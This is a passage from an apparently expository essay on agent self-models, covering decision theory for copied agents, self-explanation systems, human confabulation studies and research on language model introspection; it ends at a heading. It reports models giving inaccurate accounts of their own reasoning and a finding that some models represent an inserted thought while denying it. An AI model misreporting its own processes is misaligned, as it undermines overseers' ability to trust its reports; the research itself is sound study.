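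Choosing an action this way, by what it would be evidence of, is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, object that the robot's choice has no effect on its twin. Defecting gets the robot 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects, so it is better in both cases. A high value of m means only that cooperating would be good news about the twin, and acting for the sake of good news can be foolish. For example, if a robot tends to vacuum when the street is loud, its vacuuming is evidence of noise, but leaving the vacuum off won't make the street quieter.

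The street is not quite a fair comparison, because the robot can notice its inclination to vacuum before it acts. If the noise affects its choice only through that inclination, it learns nothing more by switching on the vacuum. But an exact copy given the same information makes the same final choice, whatever either robot has noticed beforehand. Holding the twin's choice fixed while varying the robot's means imagining the same program producing two different outputs from the same input.

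Meulemans and colleagues argue that treating an action as an intervention is right for an agent that acts on a system from outside, but artificial for one whose deliberation is part of the system. This is a fair point about prediction, though it doesn't settle which choice is rational. They also prefer evidential reasoning partly because it makes cooperation possible, but a causal theorist will regard that cooperation as the mistake. Both sides can agree that a designer who installs one program in both robots should install one that cooperates, because the designer's choice causes what both robots choose.

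### Learning that one has a twin

The robots do not need to know that they are copies. In an example that Meulemans and colleagues work out, two identical agents play the game repeatedly. Each tries to maximize only its payoff in the current round, so neither cooperates to earn cooperation later. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a copy, cooperating gains 1 point, since both get 2 instead of 1. Against an unrelated program, it loses 1 point, whatever that program does. An agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

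Suppose two identical agents each begin with a 10 percent belief that the other is a copy. Both defect at first, and every matching move is evidence that they are the same. If they give an unrelated program a 50 percent chance of defecting in each round, the probability of a copy rises to 47 percent after three rounds and 64 percent after four. From the fifth round on, both cooperate. But if they believe that one unrelated program in five always defects, a long run of defections is weaker evidence of a copy. The probability never rises above 36 percent, and both agents defect forever.

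Cooperation between similar agents is therefore possible in this theory but not guaranteed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each acts as well as it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. This state can be permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

They also prove that an agent acts exactly like one with no self-model if it plans fully and its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else. In their framework, then, self-prediction is useful either because it reduces the planning the agent must do, as in Self-AIXI, or because the way the agent chooses contains information about the rest of the world, as it does when other agents resemble it.

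The problem of the right-hand corridor also returns in a worse form for an agent that learns from its own actions, which may come to believe that any departure from its habits is a sign that it lives in a bad universe. For any fixed set of habits, there are beliefs that make those habits look best, and an agent with such beliefs never collects the evidence that would refute them. Exploring at random can correct the beliefs but may also do lasting damage.

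### When the agent is not among its own hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it lives in, including the agent itself. They guarantee this with reflective oracles or a similar construction of their own, but a real computer cannot fully reproduce either one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what can go wrong without this guarantee. It uses the predictor that weighs all programs by simplicity to predict actions and observations as a single sequence. An agent called joint AIXI then plans with those predictions.

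Wyeth and Hutter test the joint predictor on an almost trivial environment with two buttons, 0 and 1, where the agent always observes the number it has just pressed. AIXI's usual model learns this rule whatever the agent does. But they prove that for some sequences of presses, the joint predictor never converges on the rule. It has to predict the presses as well as the observations, so presses that no program could generate can keep shifting its weight towards hypotheses that are wrong about the observations.

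The failure may never occur in practice, because the counterexample uses button presses chosen to be as troublesome as possible, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever press the buttons in such an order. It also helps to change how the predictor assigns probability. The original version leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop producing output. If its predictions are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns every environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever the agent does. Whether it can also learn environments that involve chance is an open question.

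## Explaining one's own decisions

After the robot has vacuumed, its owner may ask why it did so. Giving a reason means naming a factor that made a difference to the choice, so an explanation implies something about what the robot would have chosen if that factor had been different. Whether that implication is true depends on the robot's policy. According to this argument, the robot needs a model of how it chooses in order to explain itself.

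People explain their decisions all the time. As Langley points out in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), someone who has bought a microwave oven can name the options he considered, say why he preferred the one he bought, and describe how his decision might have differed in other circumstances.

Which counterfactuals matter depends on the question. If the owner asks why the robot vacuumed instead of mopping, the answer may be that there were crumbs on the floor and not a spill. If the owner asks why it vacuumed at three instead of six, the answer may be that guests were due at five.

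The link between reasons and counterfactuals is more complicated when the robot has two sufficient reasons. Suppose it vacuums whenever there are crumbs or a timer goes off, and this afternoon both happened. It would still have vacuumed if only one had happened, just as the prisoner would still have died if only one soldier had fired. The relevant counterfactual is what the robot would have done if neither had happened.

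The need for a self-model is more doubtful, because the robot might get its counterfactuals right using only general knowledge of why robots vacuum.

### Reasons that come with the action

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that acting intentionally involves knowing an answer to "Why?". In her 1957 book *Intention*, she characterised intentional actions as those to which the question applies in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone sawing a plank accepts the question whether he answers "To make a shelf" or "No particular reason". But if someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank and he answers "I didn't know it was Smith's", he rejects the question, which means he is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though he is sawing intentionally.

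Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In her example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the man takes margarine when the list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A person's knowledge of his own intentional actions resembles the list more than the record.

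A robot that plans has something like the list. If its plan contains the step "vacuum, so that the carpet is clean when the guests arrive", it can use the plan to answer "Why did you vacuum?" without a model of how it chooses. But the plan records only the robot's purpose, not the other things that may have affected its choice of plan. For example, if the robot tends to plan vacuuming when the street is loud, the plan will contain no record of the noise.

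### An agent that reruns its decisions

One way to find out what affected a choice is to make it again under different conditions. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that used this method to explain the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, a user could select an event such as "I started using my weapons" and ask for the reason.

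1. It recalled the situation in which the pilot program had made the decision, from a memory of what had changed at each important step.
2. It disconnected the pilot program from its sensors and controls, ran it in the recalled situation, and checked that it made the same decision.
3. It removed features of the situation one at a time and ran the program again. If the program now did something else, the feature mattered.
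4. If the feature was a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tested each of that object's features in the same way.

Debrief explained the pilot's decision to use weapons by rerunning it in seven altered situations. Two reruns showed that the other aircraft mattered to the decision, and five showed which facts about it mattered, including that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer under slightly different circumstances.

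The pilot program could not inspect its own rules, so Debrief had to experiment. Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, had proposed an alternative: a program that describes its beliefs, desires, intentions and skills to itself in a single language, and uses those descriptions both to decide and to explain. Doyle warned that this would take unusually large amounts of time and memory. Debrief needed only the pilot program, a record of the situation, and a list of the features that might matter.

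Debrief stored what it found as general rules so that it could explain similar decisions later without rerunning them. It began by simulating the pilot's decisions, and the rules it stored became a separate model of how the pilot made them. Johnson describes this as an agent that learns to model itself instead of the external world.

Debrief could miss a reason that was the absence of something, such as a radar contact. Removing features one at a time also fails when either of two reasons would have been enough alone. Taking away just the crumbs or just the timer changes nothing, so the robot would conclude that neither mattered. Navy reserve pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations very helpful, but this does not show that the explanations were accurate. Better evidence is that each reason Debrief reported corresponded to a rerun in which the decision changed. Langley notes that Debrief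 also did not explain why some actions were preferable to others.

### Reports that steer the agent

Langley argues that an agent's explanations should give real insight into why it acted, not just plausible stories made up afterwards. He concludes that agents should make decisions in transparent ways, which rules out opaque policies learned from large amounts of data. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, instead tried to get honest reports from an opaque neural network.

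The agent moves through a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a made-up name, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by entering the room. It receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earns a reward for touching the right duck. It then returns to the centre and gets a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their names, so remembering them helps, but there is a 10 percent chance that the names will be shuffled before each new search.

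A standard way to make such an agent report its beliefs is to train a *decoder*, an extra part that reads the network's memory and outputs which room each duck is in. But a decoder shows only what information the memory contains, not whether the agent uses it. Feeding the report back into the network does not help much, because the network already has that information in memory and can ignore the report.

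Causal Self-Talk trains the network to use the report. On about 3 percent of training steps, chosen at random, it resets the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode but keeps the latest report. The agent then has to find the right duck, and the report is its only record of what it had learned. In this version, the reward trains the agent both to write useful reports and to follow them. Two other versions use recorded episodes. After the memory is erased, one trains the agent to recover the lost memory, and the other trains it to act as it would have with its memory intact.

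Roy and colleagues tested the reports in two ways. First, they left the agent alone and checked whether it next went to the room where it had reported the duck to be. All the agents did about equally well, including those with ordinary decoders. Then they replaced the report with one that placed the duck in a random room, and checked whether the agent went there. An ordinary decoder must fail this test, because nothing connects its report to the agent's later behaviour. Feeding the report back raised the result only slightly above chance, while all three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially.

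When the reports were sentences instead of lists of rooms, the version trained by reward still worked best, the one that imitated behaviour worked moderately well, and the one that reconstructed memory failed. Inserting correct reports about ducks the agent had not yet seen also helped it.

The second test is much more demanding than the first, but its weakness is that the researchers also had to reset the agent's memory to make the false report effective. The result therefore shows that the agent follows its report when it has no other information, but not how much the report matters when the agent's memory is intact. The reports also cover only where the agent believes the ducks are. They could support the explanation "I went left because I thought the gavagai was there", but not an account of why the agent looks for gavagais or how it weighs a long walk against a short one.

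### Explanation by an outside experimenter

An engineer can explain an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no model of itself. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes that kept agent A's pairing, both agents found the pill about 99 percent of the time, so an observer would have concluded that both were going for the pill.

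The researchers then moved the pill and changed the floor independently.

| What the researchers set | How often A went to the matching side | How often B did |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pill | about 50% | 99.6% |
| Type of floor | about 99% | about 50% |

Agent A was following the floor. This explanation consists of choice counterfactuals, as the argument requires, and the experimenters needed a model of A to state them. Agent A did not need a model of itself to act. If it could talk, it might well have said, wrongly, that it turned left to get the pill.

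To experiment on an agent from the outside, an analyst needs a way to put it back into the situation. Déletang and colleagues also consider an analyst who cannot rerun the agent and has seen it only once, when it went through an open gate and took a red pill rather than a green one. The analyst wants to know which pill it would have taken if the other gate had been open, and knows of two kinds of agent, one that seeks red pills and one that seeks green. The observed agent is almost certainly of the first kind, so the analyst can be 99 percent confident that it would have taken red again. This answer relies on knowledge of similar agents, and Déletang and colleagues say that without such knowledge we cannot make meaningful claims about what an agent would have done.

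### Explaining without access

People may explain their own choices much as that analyst does. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people say what influenced them, they judge which influences would be plausible rather than consult a memory of the process.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

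An older experiment by Norman Maier tells us more about where such reports come from. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier brushed against one cord and set it swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

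The most informative study compares people's accounts of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and judge the applicant in four respects. Five facts varied between files, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women said how each fact had influenced their judgments. Other people, who had not seen any file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

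| Judgment | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she is | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so did outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. The outsiders could guess well because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

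It is hard to be sure that an ordinary person has no access to the true cause of a decision. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga worked with patients who lacked this access because surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In an experiment in the 1970s, he and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. a chicken's claw on the right, which only the left half of his brain could see, and a snowy scene on the left, which only the right half could see. When P.S. then chose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

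The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. Asked about his choices, P.S. readily said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. P.S. is only one patient with an unusual brain, but his explanation of the shovel is an exceptionally clear case of *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of why one did something.

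Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, produced something similar in healthy people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13 percent of 354 such trials, and in at most 26 percent when later reports of noticing are included.

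Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for switched and unswitched choices. Some people praised a feature that appeared only on the face they had not chosen. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar effect for jam and tea, where tasters detected no more than a third of the switches. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the switch when experimenters take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

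Choice blindness shows that people can fluently explain a choice they did not make, but not that their explanations of real choices are false. Someone who believes he picked the face in front of him may consult his actual tastes and report what he likes about it. And not everyone confabulated. One participant said she had chosen a woman for her smile, but the picture she was holding showed a solemn woman, so her reason must have come from the original choice.

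### When people explain themselves correctly

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used some unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that readers did have some access to their reasons.

Averages are also a poor guide to whether any one person was wrong. In another of the 1977 studies, people memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of people who gave the expected answer, here Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. About half of those who gave it would have done so anyway and were right to say that the words had not influenced them, but nobody can tell which people these were. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several such problems, including that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking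 silly. The researchers had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of averages by collecting many choices from each person. People made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting models to each person's choices, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding by a single attribute. Only 40 percent of people weighed all the attributes in the way earlier studies had assumed everyone did.

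The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding people who used only one attribute, whose task was easy, lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. These weights imply which home a person would have preferred if the kitchen had been worse or the street quieter, so they are a compact way to answer counterfactual questions about choices.

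Morris and colleagues also paid observers to estimate another person's weights from a record of all that person's choices. The observers were less accurate than the people themselves. This comparison is stricter than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, in which outsiders had only a general description of the situation. The result is good evidence of *privileged access*, knowledge of one's own states that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence lacks.

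The two sets of findings are compatible. The attributes of the homes were visible, people expected them to matter, and the questions came soon after the choices. The position of a pair of stockings was also visible, but nobody expected it to matter. People seem to report well on considerations they deliberately weigh, but badly on influences that affect how those considerations look to them. For example, a shopper may know that she was looking for the finest knit but not know why the pair on the right seemed to have it.

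### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers an account of both successes and failures. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people understand themselves with the same theory of mind that they use to understand others. This ability has no direct access to their judgments and decisions, so they infer these from what they perceive, including their behaviour, circumstances, inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. The inference is so quick that it feels like direct knowledge.

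This account predicts that people will misjudge themselves in the same ways they misjudge others, which is what the job-applicant study found. It can also explain why people are better than observers at reporting how much each factor influenced their decisions. Someone who silently said "too much traffic" while looking at a home has evidence that an observer lacks, even if she has to interpret it.

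A defender of introspection could reply that noticing one's silent remarks is most of what people mean by introspection. The remaining disagreement is about whether people infer their decisions from those remarks. Researchers could test this by having people think aloud as they choose while observers listen. If the observers then explained the decisions as well as the choosers did, Carruthers's account would gain support. If the choosers still did better, they might have more direct access to their decisions, although they might also have had feelings or images that they did not mention.

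On Carruthers's account, people have no special source of information about how they decide, but they still have self-models in Minsky's sense, because they can use what they infer to answer questions about themselves.

### What a correct explanation requires

A system can explain its decisions using only a general theory of agents like itself, but those explanations will stay correct in new cases only if it has information about its own decision process.

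Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 robots. Ninety vacuum when there are crumbs, and ten have a fault that makes them vacuum at three o'clock every day instead. All of them have learned that robots of this make respond to crumbs, and they use this to explain their own behavior. One afternoon at three, there are crumbs in all 100 houses. Every robot vacuums and says it did so because of the crumbs, and 90 of the explanations are right. Yet none of the robots has used any information about itself. The owner of a faulty robot will discover the mistake when the robot ignores crumbs at ten in the morning or vacuums a clean carpet at three.

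The general theory is therefore good enough for a typical agent in familiar cases, so a high rate of correct explanations is weak evidence of self-knowledge. As with forecasts of success, a better test is to change the robot and see whether its explanations change too. Suppose an engineer replaces a normal robot's response to crumbs with a timer without telling it. If the robot relies on the general theory, it will keep giving crumbs as its reason. If it reruns its decisions as Debrief did, it will find that removing the crumbs does not change them but changing the time does. The same test suits a language model that gives fluent reasons for its answers.

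A robot that answers from a stored description of itself could fail this test even if the description was accurate when the robot made it. Debrief would have had this problem if someone had changed the pilot program, because it reran a decision only when no stored rule covered it. The robot needs a way to detect changes in how it makes decisions, for example by occasionally rerunning a few and comparing the results with its description.

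## What language models know about their own workings

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions about itself as fluently as questions about anything else, and researchers can check its answers in ways that are impossible with people. They can rerun the model in exactly the same situation as often as they like, record the activity inside it, and alter that activity to see whether its answers change.

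A language model's fluent description of its own thinking is, by itself, weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the method that schools teach, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

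### Two requirements

A language model may answer a question about itself correctly without examining itself. For example, it may describe itself as a language model only because its developers trained it to.

One requirement for self-knowledge is privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a woman who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that an experimenter used on her while she slept, and correctly reports a fever. She lacks privileged access because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

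*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds the requirement that the report come from a *second-order* process, one that represents something about the system's other states, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on an internal state that represents the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection. In another of the paper's examples, a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity exceeds some threshold. The rule could be right every time without monitoring anything as a state of its own.

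By Minsky's looser definition of a model, the threshold rule is a tiny self-model that we can use to answer one question. That is enough for an engineer who wants a warning light. The second-order requirement matters more to someone who wants to know whether the system will also answer untested questions correctly.

A language model's correct answer about itself could come from at least four sources. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that developers trained a model to prefer shorter answers without telling it.

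| Source of the model's answer | Would its description of itself change? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of language models in general | No |
| Learned facts about itself | Only if the training also changed those facts |
| Self-simulation, or running its own process on a made-up case | Yes, if it can run the case internally |
| A model of how it chooses | Yes, if it keeps that model up to date |

### Predicting one's own answers

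In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict properties of their own answers without first writing the answers down. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked for the second letter of its answer. They also asked models whether a number they would give was even, and whether they would choose the option that brought more wealth.

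Without training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both had the same evidence. They then tested both on new kinds of prompts.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
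|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage does not come from one of them being more capable. More data would not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

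The researchers also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and trained it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts. They gave it no description of the change. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4 percent of the time and its old ones 21.7 percent. If it had relied on a fixed store of facts about itself, its predictions would have matched the old answers better.

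Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own behaviour. To predict the second letter of an answer, for example, earlier layers of the network might work out the answer, "Fuji", and later layers pick out the "u". This would explain why the models' predictions changed when their behaviour did. It would also explain why they could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a network is unlikely to compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. But the researchers did not look for this mechanism inside the models.

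If the suggestion is right, these models have privileged access without any second-order process. They can find out what they would do without learning why. The models' advantage in predicting themselves did not extend to every kind of behaviour. When asked whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

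Llama and GPT-4o also differ greatly from each other, which may be the only reason each predicts its own behavior better than the other can. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. Some were near-copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

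The researchers used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. For each pair, they calculated how much more probable a model finds one sentence than the other:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They then asked the model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near-copy's, but they did not. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when models had to choose the more likely next word.

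Grammar questions are about English, though, so a model can answer them correctly without drawing on its own probabilities. The word-prediction test partly addresses this objection, because it included strings of random words that have no correct continuation. The studies also differ because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict their own behavior. The two studies are therefore compatible, since training may enable a model to use information that it otherwise would not.

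Controlling for similarity also makes the test very hard to pass. A near-copy can predict the original by simulating itself, just as a household robot can predict another of the same make. A model that simulates itself might therefore not be measurably better at predicting itself than its near-copy is.

### Clues in plain sight

Some of a language model's apparent self-knowledge turns out to be information it could have read from its input. In an earlier study, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly guessed its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The study treated this as a simple case of introspection.

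Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's from the same text, and neither judgment was better than chance.

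This is a clear case of general knowledge about language models passing for self-knowledge. It is weaker evidence that models cannot introspect, because the network may contain no information about the temperature setting, which takes effect only after the network has calculated the probability of each possible word.

In another kind of test, researchers label sentences according to a model's internal activity as it reads them, then show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input did at least as well as Llama 3.1, so success may not show privileged access, even though the labels come from inside the model. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

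The same problem appeared in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. The model reads false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and has to judge how far its internal activity still favours Paris. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46 percent of the time. A classifier given only the two words, here "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent of the time.

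### Reporting preferences that nobody stated

To rule out such clues, researchers can give a model characteristics that it could not guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character's options had five attributes, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher total

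w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes and w₁ to w₅ the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those implied by the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the same models' correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. People choosing between homes reached about 0.8 in a similar test, though they were reporting their own preferences.

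The preference weights in this experiment were Macbeth's, which suggests a less impressive explanation than introspection. The model may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as it might from a novel, and used that fact both to make choices and to report the preference. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to know whether the models introspect.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside Qwen3 models of five sizes with the same training. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately, long after it had learned to choose.

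| Stage of training (32-billion-parameter model) | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model to report anything. By removing parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer, the researchers found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that later layers can put a preference into words only if earlier layers have already retrieved it. Results from a smaller model support this idea. It could not report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

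In Minsky's terms, the early version contains information about its preferences that the rest of the network cannot use to answer questions. It still chooses well, so a system doesn't need to report on itself accurately to make competent choices.

Atkinson and colleagues then measured whether models use the same parts of the network to choose and to report. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They scored each model on how much the two tasks relied on the same parts, where 1 means that the same parts matter equally for both. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices have a common cause. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so a model's score isn't enough to tell whether its report is reliable. The common cause may also be just a stored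 fact about the character.

### Inserting a thought

A model cannot use a stored fact to find out what is happening inside it now. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models detect when someone interferes with their internal activity.

1. He recorded the model's activity as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for dust.
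2. He told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, he added the dust pattern to its activity while it answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning its subject, such as dust, and then identified that subject correctly. Without this rule, the inserted pattern might have made the model talk about dust, and the model could then have noticed the oddity by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the strength and network layer that worked best. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one.

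In one failed trial, the model responded to an inserted "ocean" pattern with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With very strong insertions, the model stopped answering the question and talked only about the concept. Even in successful trials, it may have made up details, such as how the thought felt.

Lindsey also tested whether the patterns just made the model more inclined to answer yes. With the patterns inserted during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this bias is a problem in small models. After correcting for it in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models, the study still found some introspective ability in those with at least two to three billion parameters, and generally more in larger ones.

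In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Inserting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. So although the reason was invented, the model's judgment that the word was its own did depend on its earlier internal state. It seems to compare the word with a record of what it was about to say, much as a fly compares what it sees with a copy of its own command to turn.

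### Noticing that something is wrong

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting insertions requires privileged access, because the input is the same whether or not anything has been inserted. But they object that "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they left the network unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

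The researchers could not run this test on Claude, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected insertions, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. Llama, though an older model, detected them more often than Claude had. But both models also tended to classify the obsession prompts as inserted thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation by the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish it from an inserted thought.

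When "inserted thought" and "nothing" were the only options, "inserted thought" was arguably the better description of a prompt that tells the model to be obsessed with something. The failure with three options is more damaging because it shows that these models' reports do not specifically track interference with their activity. The models may still have information about their own state, just as a robot can notice that its grip is abnormal without knowing whether a motor has failed or someone has greased the vase. Singh and colleagues themselves point out that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

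*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. In its task, the visible text stays the same and the model has to report which position in the text the researchers interfered with, so detecting that something is wrong is not enough. The study also presents evidence against a direct link from the disturbance to the answer, the kind of shortcut that the second-order requirement excludes.

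Noticing an insertion and naming it appear to be separate abilities. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models are much better at detecting an insertion than at identifying what was inserted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, in open models, the two abilities depend on largely different parts of the network. It also found that models can detect more than they usually report. Removing the activity patterns that make a model refuse requests improved detection by 53 percent, without a meaningful rise in false alarms. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reviews research reporting that some models represent an insertion internally while denying it in their answers.

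### Which change would have changed the answer?

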